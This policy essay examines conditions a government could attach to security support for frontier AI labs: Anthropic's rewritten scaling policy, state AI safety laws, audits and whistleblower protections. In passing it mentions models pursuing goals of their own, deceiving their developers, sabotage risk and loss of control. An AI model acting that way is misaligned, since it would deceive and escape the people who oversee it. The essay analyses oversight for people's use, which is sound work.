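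The Commerce Department could also turn down one company and spend the money on another, because it had more requests than it could fund. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that advanced chipmakers alone had requested more than $70 billion, against about $28 billion that the department planned to spend on them. Officials running a programme to bring every leading lab up to SL5 would not have that choice. On the other hand, chipmakers signed for the grants even though they could have claimed a separate tax credit without taking a grant. The credit was worth 25% of their investment and had no childcare requirement.

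This programme has no equivalent of the studies of banks and hospitals, because nobody can observe which factories companies would have built without the grants, or how much childcare they would have provided without the condition. More than two years passed between the law and the big final awards, but the department also had to set up an office, negotiate with each company and carry out environmental reviews, so we can't tell how much of the delay the extra terms caused. The programme is evidence that companies will accept conditions like these, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the grants or the conditions changed what companies did.

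Intel's case raises the separate question of whether the terms will last. In November 2024 the company won a final award of up to $7.86 billion. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, according to Intel's announcement. The money came from $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to share in the resulting profits. Reuters reported that the revised deal also dropped earlier project milestones.

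A lab might accept a deal from one administration and face new demands from the next, as the banks did when Congress tightened the pay limits. If a lab would gain $100 million by accepting but sees a one-in-four chance of later demands that would cost it $500 million, the expected cost is $125 million, and it should refuse. Officials would then have to offer more or bind themselves to the original terms. Gekker and colleagues cite a RAND analysis of American public-private partnerships whose contracts often run for more than twenty years, and a long contract with fixed terms would reduce the lab's risk.

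Fixed terms would protect the safety duties too. Intel and the government agreed to drop Intel's profit-sharing clause less than a year after the final award. A lab and a friendly administration could drop an alignment clause in the same way, unless Congress had written it into law or some third party had the right to object.

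## Requiring labs to follow a safety framework

In return for security support, a government could require a lab to publish a safety framework, to follow the one it has published, or to bring its framework up to a standard that someone else wrote. Requiring publication would demand nothing new from most labs. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

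Each duty needs its own inspector, evidence and penalty. No existing programme uses the arrangement below, but it would be workable:

| Condition | Who checks | Evidence | If the lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has a framework | The official who signs the agreement | The published text | No support until the lab publishes one |
| The lab follows its framework | An independent auditor | Dated test results, records of decisions, staff interviews | The lab repays a cash instalment, and officials suspend new clearances until it corrects the fault |
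| The framework meets an outside standard | Government testers or assessors they accredit | The auditor's evidence and the testers' own trials of the model | The lab may not train or run that model at a government-backed site, and repeated failure excludes it from the next round of support |

These penalties affect money, new privileges and the use of particular models. They leave the guards around existing weights in place.

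An auditor checking whether a lab follows its safety framework needs dated records and interviews to tell, for example, whether the lab ran a required test before deciding to release a model or rushed through it afterwards. But even a thorough auditor can only compare the lab's conduct with the lab's own framework, which the lab can rewrite.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), originally required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such pledge.

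The rewrite also changed Anthropic's security commitments. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy would have committed the company to the equivalent of RAND's SL4 for more capable models. Version 3.0 includes SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

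Anthropic also raised one of its danger thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. Two weeks before the change, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but that crossing it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

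The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid the duty. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. But an auditor checking the company against its own policy on 23 February and again on 25 February would have applied different tests, and the company could have passed both.

Earlier edits had similar effects on a smaller scale. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after a three-month deadline, and its revised policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a foreign state. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.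 Anthropic called the change minor, but a government trying to keep foreign spies out of a lab would care about it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it. The second version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protection had reached a dangerous threshold or was about to. Karnofsky accepts that many people thought the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. This is one person's account, but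 it is a reason for officials to rely only on what the agreement requires.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, it says, it would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the world might be no safer.

Anthropic had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its post announcing version 3.0 gives biology as an example (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

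The company adds that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and that it could not meet the highest security standards alone.

A further reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have brought costly safeguards or even a pause. They disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that it was better to drop a promise openly than to leave in place one that the company would not follow. They also value the new reports on overall risk, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models that only its own staff use. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

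Public security support would weaken some of these reasons. If the government provides the help that SL5 requires, it can fairly ask the lab to commit to SL4 again. Putting the same clause in every agreement would also ease labs' fear of domestic rivals, though not of foreign ones. But support would not make the thresholds clearer, and it could make labs more reluctant to admit that a model had crossed one if the admission put government money at risk. Someone outside the lab should therefore decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

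### Keeping the commitments fixed

The simplest fix is for the agreement to name the version of the framework in force at signing and require the lab to follow it, even if the lab later publishes a different one. A lab that expected this might weaken its framework before signing, so officials could instead name the version in force the day before they announced the programme.

A frozen framework would go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its framework between 24 February and 26 May 2026. One of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some specified tests with others it considered stronger, a change that might have counted as a breach if the text had been strictly frozen.

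Officials could instead require advance notice of changes. This would give them time to object, but a lab willing to explain its changes could still make them. Anthropic announced the February rewrite and gave its reasons at length, so it could easily have met a notice requirement.

An intermediate rule would let a lab strengthen its framework freely but require consent to weaken it. It can be hard to judge whether a revision weakens a framework overall. Version 3.0, for example, removed the pause pledge but added the risk reports. Officials could avoid that judgement by protecting a short list of clauses, such as those on the minimum security level, the tests required before release or internal use, and who can grant exceptions. The lab could revise everything else.

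A lab required to follow a safety framework would probably want an exception in case a reckless rival pulled ahead. Officials should decide when that exception applies, because they have intelligence on foreign developers.

How well labs follow any of these rules depends on the money at stake. Let *W* be the payment officials could withhold, *q* the chance they would do so, and *c* the cost to the lab of obeying a clause. A lab that considers only its finances obeys when *c < qW*. If *W* is $500 million and *q* is 80%, it will obey any clause that costs less than $400 million.

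Running a test on time costs far less than that, but a pause could cost more. Suppose a lab with OpenAI's reported revenue of about $70 billion a year expects a new model to increase its sales by a tenth. Each month of delay would cost it about $580 million, so it would release the model and give up the payment. To enforce a duty that expensive, officials would need to withhold something worth more to the lab, such as permission to train its next model at a government-built site.

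### What the state laws already require

The law already requires the largest labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

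SB 53 largely lets each lab decide what its safety framework contains, including its danger thresholds and safeguards. The lab must follow its own framework, but the law sets no outside standard of acceptable risk. Only California's attorney general can sue to recover a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI's reported revenue is about $1 million every seven and a half minutes.

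New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois adds audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else.

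Illinois's governor signed the state's law, SB 315, in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. From 2028, large developers must publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain each deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

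An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* included rules meant to keep auditors honest. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the company could not make payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors would see unredacted documents, though the company could require them to read the documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Officials could copy these rules into a support agreement.

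An agreement that refers only to "the lab's safety framework" would invite a dispute over which document it means, because a lab may have more than one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the RSP without changing the document that California enforces.

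### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union comes closer to an outside standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and a code of practice describes how they can show that they comply. Several American labs have signed the code. The testing organisation METR (2025) wrote an example framework, based mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security, that shows how a hypothetical developer would identify risks, analyse them and decide which ones it can accept.

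Companies that follow the code still make many of these decisions themselves, but they must justify them to European officials. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, 3% is $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times California's maximum for one violation.

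The American accord of 29 September has no comparable penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Duball also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus in Congress on federal legislation as "elusive".

The accord's promises would be an easy starting point for a condition on support, because six companies have already publicly accepted them. If support agreements required the accord's outside audits and board committees, officials could withhold support from a company that dropped them. This requirement would change the conduct only of signatories that would otherwise have broken their promises.

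### What a support agreement could add

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. A federal condition that only repeated those practices would add even less than SB 53, so officials should look for gaps in what labs already do.

SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them without causing such harm, the lab would not have to report the theft under that rule. Loss of control of a model likewise counts only if it kills or injures someone, although SB 53 separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A support agreement could require the lab to report every theft of weights and every loss of control.

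An agreement could also cover companies too small for the state laws. A start-up with revenue below $500 million might train a frontier model, and the government could ask it for a safety framework in return for guarding the model's weights. Officials could also demand audits in 2027, a year before Illinois does, and read the passages that labs redact from published documents.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a federal contract for a secure site forbade a lab to disclose how it manages risk there, the lab could argue that it no longer had to publish that part of its framework. Officials drafting the contract could prevent this by stating that it leaves the lab's state duties intact. If secrecy made that impossible, they could require the lab to give the full framework to a federal agency.

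An outside standard would add the most, but no settled one exists. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that a rule such as "keep the risk below a set level" would lead to prolonged disputes over how to measure the risk. Officials could more easily start with procedures. They could require a lab to test a model before its own staff use it widely, to let outsiders repeat the most important tests, and to give someone outside the product team the power to stop a release. A lab could follow all these steps and still release a dangerous model, but an auditor could check whether it had followed them.

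### OpenAI's blueprint and Khan's critique

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes federal rules that would address some of these gaps. Congress would adopt the common elements of the three state laws, including annual independent audits, and override state laws on the same risks. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. For sensitive uses, federal agencies would refuse to buy products that relied on unevaluated models.

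In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines the plan line by line. She points out that the audit would test whether a lab complied with its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified, and that the lab would choose and pay the auditor. She also doubts that the government needs to create a private industry of auditors. Such industries are useful when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors could start sooner and might be more independent.

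Khan also criticises the deadline, because it would let a company release its model without an evaluation whenever the centre was overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead. She warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal methods were ready, developers might for a time face neither set of rules. To show how long that preparation can take, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

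OpenAI anticipates part of this criticism by proposing to delay mandatory evaluation until the centre is ready and to have the centre certify private assessors. But it doesn't propose a similar delay for overriding state law, so Khan's warning about a gap still applies. Her case for government assessors is strong when a lab receives security support, because the agency protecting a site will already have staff with security clearances there. The centre's small budget might also grow, since Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget.

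Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Williams and Freund had argued in their analysis of the RSP that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it dropped the pause pledge because it could not accept being the only lab bound by it. A government could act on that claim by offering every supported lab an agreement that gives the government the same right to stop a release.

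### What an audit would have to show

A clean audit could mean that a lab had worked hard or that its framework required very little. To learn whether a condition had changed a lab's behavior, officials would need to know how the lab behaved before it signed. They could have auditors review the previous year and count how many required tests the lab finished before the decisions that depended on them, and how often managers granted exceptions. A trial audit, which Levi and colleagues suggest developers consider before Illinois's duty begins, could provide some of this evidence.

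Illinois's audits could also provide a comparison, because they will cover large labs whether or not they accept federal help. Suppose the share of tests finished on time rose from 60% to 90% at supported labs, and from 60% to 80% at other labs under state law. Officials could credit the support agreement with at most 10 of the 30 percentage points. That estimate would be rough, since there are only about five labs and some would have chosen the support because they were already careful. Auditors would also have to count the same things in every lab, which Illinois's general question about substantial compliance does not ensure.

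Officials might learn more from individual decisions. An auditor could look for a release the lab delayed, or a model whose access it restricted, and check whether staff cited the protected clause at the time. The lab's launch plans from before the dispute would help show what it had intended to do. Without those plans, an auditor could credit the condition with a decision the lab would have made anyway, like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

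Auditors should also record every change to the framework and how close the lab's newest model was to a threshold at the time. If the lab judged a model to be just below a threshold, outside testers could repeat the test. If they often placed such models above it, officials would have good reason to think the lab was using its own measurements to avoid its duties.

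## Requiring whistleblower protections

An auditor checking whether a lab follows its safety framework sees mostly the records the lab hands over. If a team skipped a test and its managers approved the model anyway, an engineer on that team may be the only person who knows and objects. A government could therefore require any lab that accepts security support to protect employees who report such lapses. The support makes this protection more necessary, because measures that keep spies out also make it harder for staff to raise concerns.

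### Fewer witnesses with more to lose

Secure sites divide work into compartments, so employees see only what their jobs require. Suppose 200 people at an ordinary lab can look up a model's test results, and each has a 2% chance of reporting a serious problem. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 98%. If a compartment cuts the group to ten, the chance falls to about 18%. If those ten are also half as likely to report, it falls below 10%. To restore even a 50% chance, each of the ten would have to be more than three times as likely to report as each of the original 200. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how colleagues influence one another, but a lab that limits access this way has to make reporting much safer to keep the same chance that someone will report a problem.

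Speaking out is more dangerous at a classified site, where an employee risks prosecution and can no longer enter the building after losing a clearance. Many lab employees also need their employer to sponsor their visas. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers would not stop a lab from retaliating by withdrawing that sponsorship.

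Monitoring software meant to catch spies can also flag an engineer who opens test logs outside her own project to check a suspicion, because her activity looks much like theft. Such monitoring will probably grow. A Senate bill introduced in September would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report on their staff vetting and insider-threat measures, and to recertify at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

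Labs have a legitimate concern about theft. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company steal a rival's weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. But someone reporting a skipped test needs only the test record, or sometimes just proof that there isn't one, and a condition of security support could exclude weights and training methods from protected disclosures.

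It is uncertain how much insiders at AI labs would reveal. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures may not apply to AI labs, because fraud leaves missing money as evidence, while a skipped safety test may leave none.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, even using only public facts. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised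 and promised not to enforce the terms.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that existing laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers that worried them came from legal activity. In July 2024, OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), the complaint alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The employees had to present their concern about AI safety as a breach of securities rules because no AI safety law covered it.

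Such agreements can silence people even if they never reach a court. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that going to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". A few quotations can't show how common that belief is, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC has treated imposing a silencing agreement as an offence in itself. It brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

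Officials could copy the SEC's approach in a support agreement without waiting for Congress, and compliance would be easier to check than with most safety conditions. They would read the lab's standard employment, severance and confidentiality contracts before the first payment and refuse to pay until the lab removed any clause that could deter whistleblowing.

Retaliation is much harder to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the outcome of a dispute like this depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

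### A skipped test in California and in Europe

In a hypothetical case, a lab's published framework promises to test how well each new model can break into computer networks before the lab's own staff use it. The lab is running late and skips the test, then tells the agency supporting it that it has followed the framework. An engineer in San Francisco discovers that the test never took place, reports this to her manager and then to the government, and loses her job.

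When Bullock and Arnold considered a similar case in mid-2025, they doubted the employee would have any legal recourse. SB 53 has since changed the law in California. It requires large labs to follow their own frameworks, so skipping the test may break state law. It also bars them from punishing certain employees who report a violation to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior.

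SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models qualifies, but one who maintains the computers and noticed that the test had never run probably does not. Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting disclosures only where the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. That threshold applies to reports of danger, but not to reports that SB 53 itself has been breached.

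An older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, closes most of the gap. It protects California employees in general if they report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company. The engineer has a claim whatever her job, if the promise to test appears in the framework that California enforces. If the lab made the promise only in a separate voluntary policy, it may have broken no law, and she would have to show a catastrophic danger instead. Her right to hand over confidential papers also depends on whether the promise is in that framework. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI notes that this applies only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law.

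The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, so a missing evaluation could count as a breach. The directive covers contractors, volunteers and former staff, and requires an employer that dismisses a whistleblower to prove it had another reason. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch.

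All this would help a colleague in the lab's Dublin office much more than the engineer in San Francisco. The engineer could send a report to the European Commission, but the directive works through member states' national laws, and a Californian court would probably not apply Irish law to her dismissal. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

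### What federal money brings with it

When a lab accepts a federal grant or contract, another law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers its staff whether or not the agreement mentions it. *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, as the section is titled, forbids contractors, grantees, subcontractors and subgrantees to punish employees for certain disclosures. A companion section, 10 U.S.C. 4701, provides the same protection when the Pentagon funds the work.

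Other kinds of support, such as a tax credit, a warning about a spy or a free simulated attack, do not by themselves make a lab a contractor or a grantee. The Pentagon also funds many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which the statutes don't mention and which are legally neither procurement contracts nor grants. Some large labs already sell to the government. The Vanguard USA reports Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. To the extent that those companies already count as contractors, new support would give their staff no additional protection under these laws.

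The U.S. Code protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the disclosure does not concern the grant. A reported violation of law, however, must relate to a federal contract or grant.

The engineer would struggle to prove a specific danger, since the lab skipped the test that would have revealed one. If the grant pays only for guards and fences and doesn't mention the framework, the skipped test also has little to do with the grant. If the agreement requires the lab to follow its framework, the test is much more closely related to the grant, but breaking a promise in a contract isn't obviously a violation of "law, rule, or regulation". Her best ground is the lab's assurance to the agency, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime and this statement concerned the grant.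 Requiring the lab to certify its compliance therefore protects her as well as informing officials.

To be protected, a whistleblower must also tell the right person. Nova Southeastern University's explanation of the rule for its staff lists members of Congress and their committees' representatives, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside federal agencies), GAO, the Justice Department and other law enforcement, courts and grand juries, company officials who can address the misconduct, and federal employees who oversee the contract or grant. Journalists are not on the list. Scientists from the Commerce Department's testing centre who evaluate the lab's models are not on it either unless they also oversee the agreement, so officials should give them that role in writing.

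If the lab dismisses her, she can complain to the agency's inspector general. According to the legal reference site PolicyRisk, the Pentagon's version of the rule gives the inspector general 180 days to report, or up to 360 if the whistleblower agrees to an extension, and then gives the head of the agency 30 days to act. She could therefore wait more than a year for an order. Under Section 4712, she has two years to sue after exhausting this procedure.

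Both laws contain a large exception for the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code excludes disclosures by employees of an intelligence agency's contractors or grantees if the information relates to the agency's activities or the employee discovered it while working for the agency. The NSA is an intelligence agency, while most of the Department of Energy is not. The engineer might therefore have a remedy if the Department of Energy signs the agreement but not if the NSA does, even with the same guards, lab and skipped test.

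A bill that the Senate passed on 29 April would remove this exception from both laws, according to the Congressional Record (2026). It would also protect employees who refuse an illegal order connected with a contract and prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements to escape the rules. A House committee had already approved a matching bill unanimously. Both bills lapse if this Congress does not finish them before the next one convenes in January.

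### The bill before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff at AI companies whether or not their employer took federal money. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report to officials, Congress or a superior. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay.

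The bill covers security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, which suits a security programme well. The only other subjects it covers are violations of federal law, which would not include a breach of SB 53, and a lab's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law requires the employee to show that the employer responded badly, and that a lab could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. In the engineer's case, the lab might argue that it planned to run the test later.

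The bill's prospects are poor for this year and unclear for the next. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but on 14 July the Senate's 50 to 46 vote to open debate fell short of the number needed to proceed, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the final text at the start of December.

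Congress could also weaken California's protections. The Great American AI Act, a House draft published in June, includes whistleblower protections but would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, is now reworking a related bill to override only weaker state laws. Whistleblower terms in a support agreement would remain in force under either approach.

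### When an insider can sue on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the army, offers a stronger remedy. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The Act also protects the insider from retaliation. Legal 500 mentions the Act as a possible source of payment for AI whistleblowers, for example when a company exaggerates its use of AI.

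The route would work for a safety condition if the agreement made payment conditional on compliance with the framework and the lab certified its compliance with each payment request. Suppose the lab in the engineer's case received a $100 million instalment because of its false assurance. If a court decided that the government would have paid nothing had it known the truth, damages could reach $300 million. If the court counted only the value of the missing test, say $2 million, damages would be $6 million.

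The Justice Department already enforces security terms this way. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit in which a former cybersecurity manager accused it of misrepresenting its compliance with the security rules in federal contracts. He received $2.61 million.

This approach appeals to supporters of safety conditions because the penalty costs the lab money but leaves its models protected. An insider can also act when officials would rather not know about a violation. These advantages partly address the problem that a government is reluctant to withdraw security from a lab that breaks its commitments.

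Official reluctance can still hinder an insider's suit. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a false statement creates liability only if it is material to the government's decision to pay, and that calling a term a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If officials know about a breach and keep paying, a court will probably conclude that the term was immaterial. The government can also have the suit dismissed over the insider's objection. Separately, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the provisions letting insiders sue were unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had upheld them.

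The Act also covers less than it seems to. It exempts tax claims, so it does not cover a false statement made to obtain a tax credit. Nor does it apply to a lab that receives only warnings or vetting, because such a lab makes no claim for money.

Labs might refuse help that carried this risk. In the earlier example, a lab that receives $2 billion for its security measure and accepts a $500 million safety duty comes out $100 million ahead. If one false certificate tainted the whole payment, the lab could owe $6 billion, so a one-in-sixty chance of that would cancel the gain. The law does not punish honest mistakes, but it covers reckless disregard for the truth, and a framework full of words such as "appropriate" and "significant" leaves much open to dispute. A lab might also worry about what a future administration would ask it to certify. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make grant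 recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law, and agree that this is material under the False Claims Act.

Officials could reduce the risk and keep the remedy. If they tied the certificate to a separate safety instalment of $50 million, the lab could owe at most about $150 million, and the deal would remain worthwhile unless the chance of paying that reached two in three. Most tests cost far less than $150 million, so the smaller liability should still be enough to get them done. The lab could also certify facts, such as the date it completed each listed test, instead of its general compliance.

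### Reporting from inside a classified site

If the engineer works at a government-guarded site and the test results are classified because they would describe how the model attacks networks, none of the laws above lets her give them to someone without a clearance. PolicyRisk's summary of 4712 states this limit expressly.

Since 1998, federal law has given staff and contractors of intelligence agencies a classified route for reporting an "urgent concern". They take it to an inspector general, who passes it to the head of the agency for delivery to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks. An employee of a lab that only receives help from the NSA might not be able to use this route, because the lab isn't working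 for the agency.

The NSA's non-disclosure agreements can also discourage reporting. In August an inspector general found that they lack provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). If lab employees signed the same forms to enter a secure site, they would have little reason to think they could report anything.

Protecting the engineer's clearance is harder. The law forbids agencies to withdraw a clearance in retaliation. However, courts have generally refused to second-guess clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, so her appeal would stay within the executive branch. The lab doesn't decide who keeps a clearance, but its security office must report concerns about cleared staff, and it could report that she opened files outside her compartment. If the agency then suspended her clearance, the lab could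 say that it let her go only because she was no longer allowed into the building.

Most ways to protect whistleblowers who handle classified information involve naming in advance the people they can safely talk to. The agreement could list the supporting agency's inspector general, cleared staff of the relevant congressional committees and a few cleared technical experts, and state that telling them is never an unauthorised disclosure. The list should include more than one branch of government, because a channel that depends on one official closes when that official leaves. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

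Whoever receives a report also has to be able to understand it. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts available. An inspector general's office knows how to trace misspent money but may not know whether a missing network-attack test matters. It could borrow testers with security clearances from the Commerce Department's centre, though the centre is small.

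The terms of support could also require the inspector general to approve any action against a whistleblower's clearance for a set period after her report, except in an emergency. Meanwhile, the lab would keep paying her and give her unclassified work. A spy could file a report to delay losing access, so officials should be able to cut off access immediately without stopping a whistleblower's pay.

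Careful classification could make some of this unnecessary. The fact that nobody ran a network-attack test usually does not need to be secret, even if the results would. If the agreement made the dates and completion of required tests unclassified, the engineer could report the gap to California's attorney general without revealing classified information.

### What the drafting guides recommend

The main guides come from groups that campaign for whistleblowers, so they say more about employees' needs than about employers' costs. They agree on most points. The terms that would fit a support agreement are these:

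- Employees may report dangers to the public as well as violations of state or federal law. Wilson and colleagues add breaches of a company's public commitments, which would cover a promise made only in a voluntary policy.
- A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be mistaken, and reports that a safety tester makes as part of the job count too.
- Protection extends to former staff, contractors and outside evaluators, including unpaid ones, and to people who help a whistleblower.
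- The lab runs an anonymous internal channel that answers to the board, and updates the person who reported every month.
- No contract may forbid or discourage a report, and the lab reminds staff of this every year.
- The employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Any punishment within 90 days of a report counts as retaliation unless the lab proves otherwise.
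- Remedies include lost equity, temporary protection for visa holders, and a court order keeping the employee in her job while the case continues.
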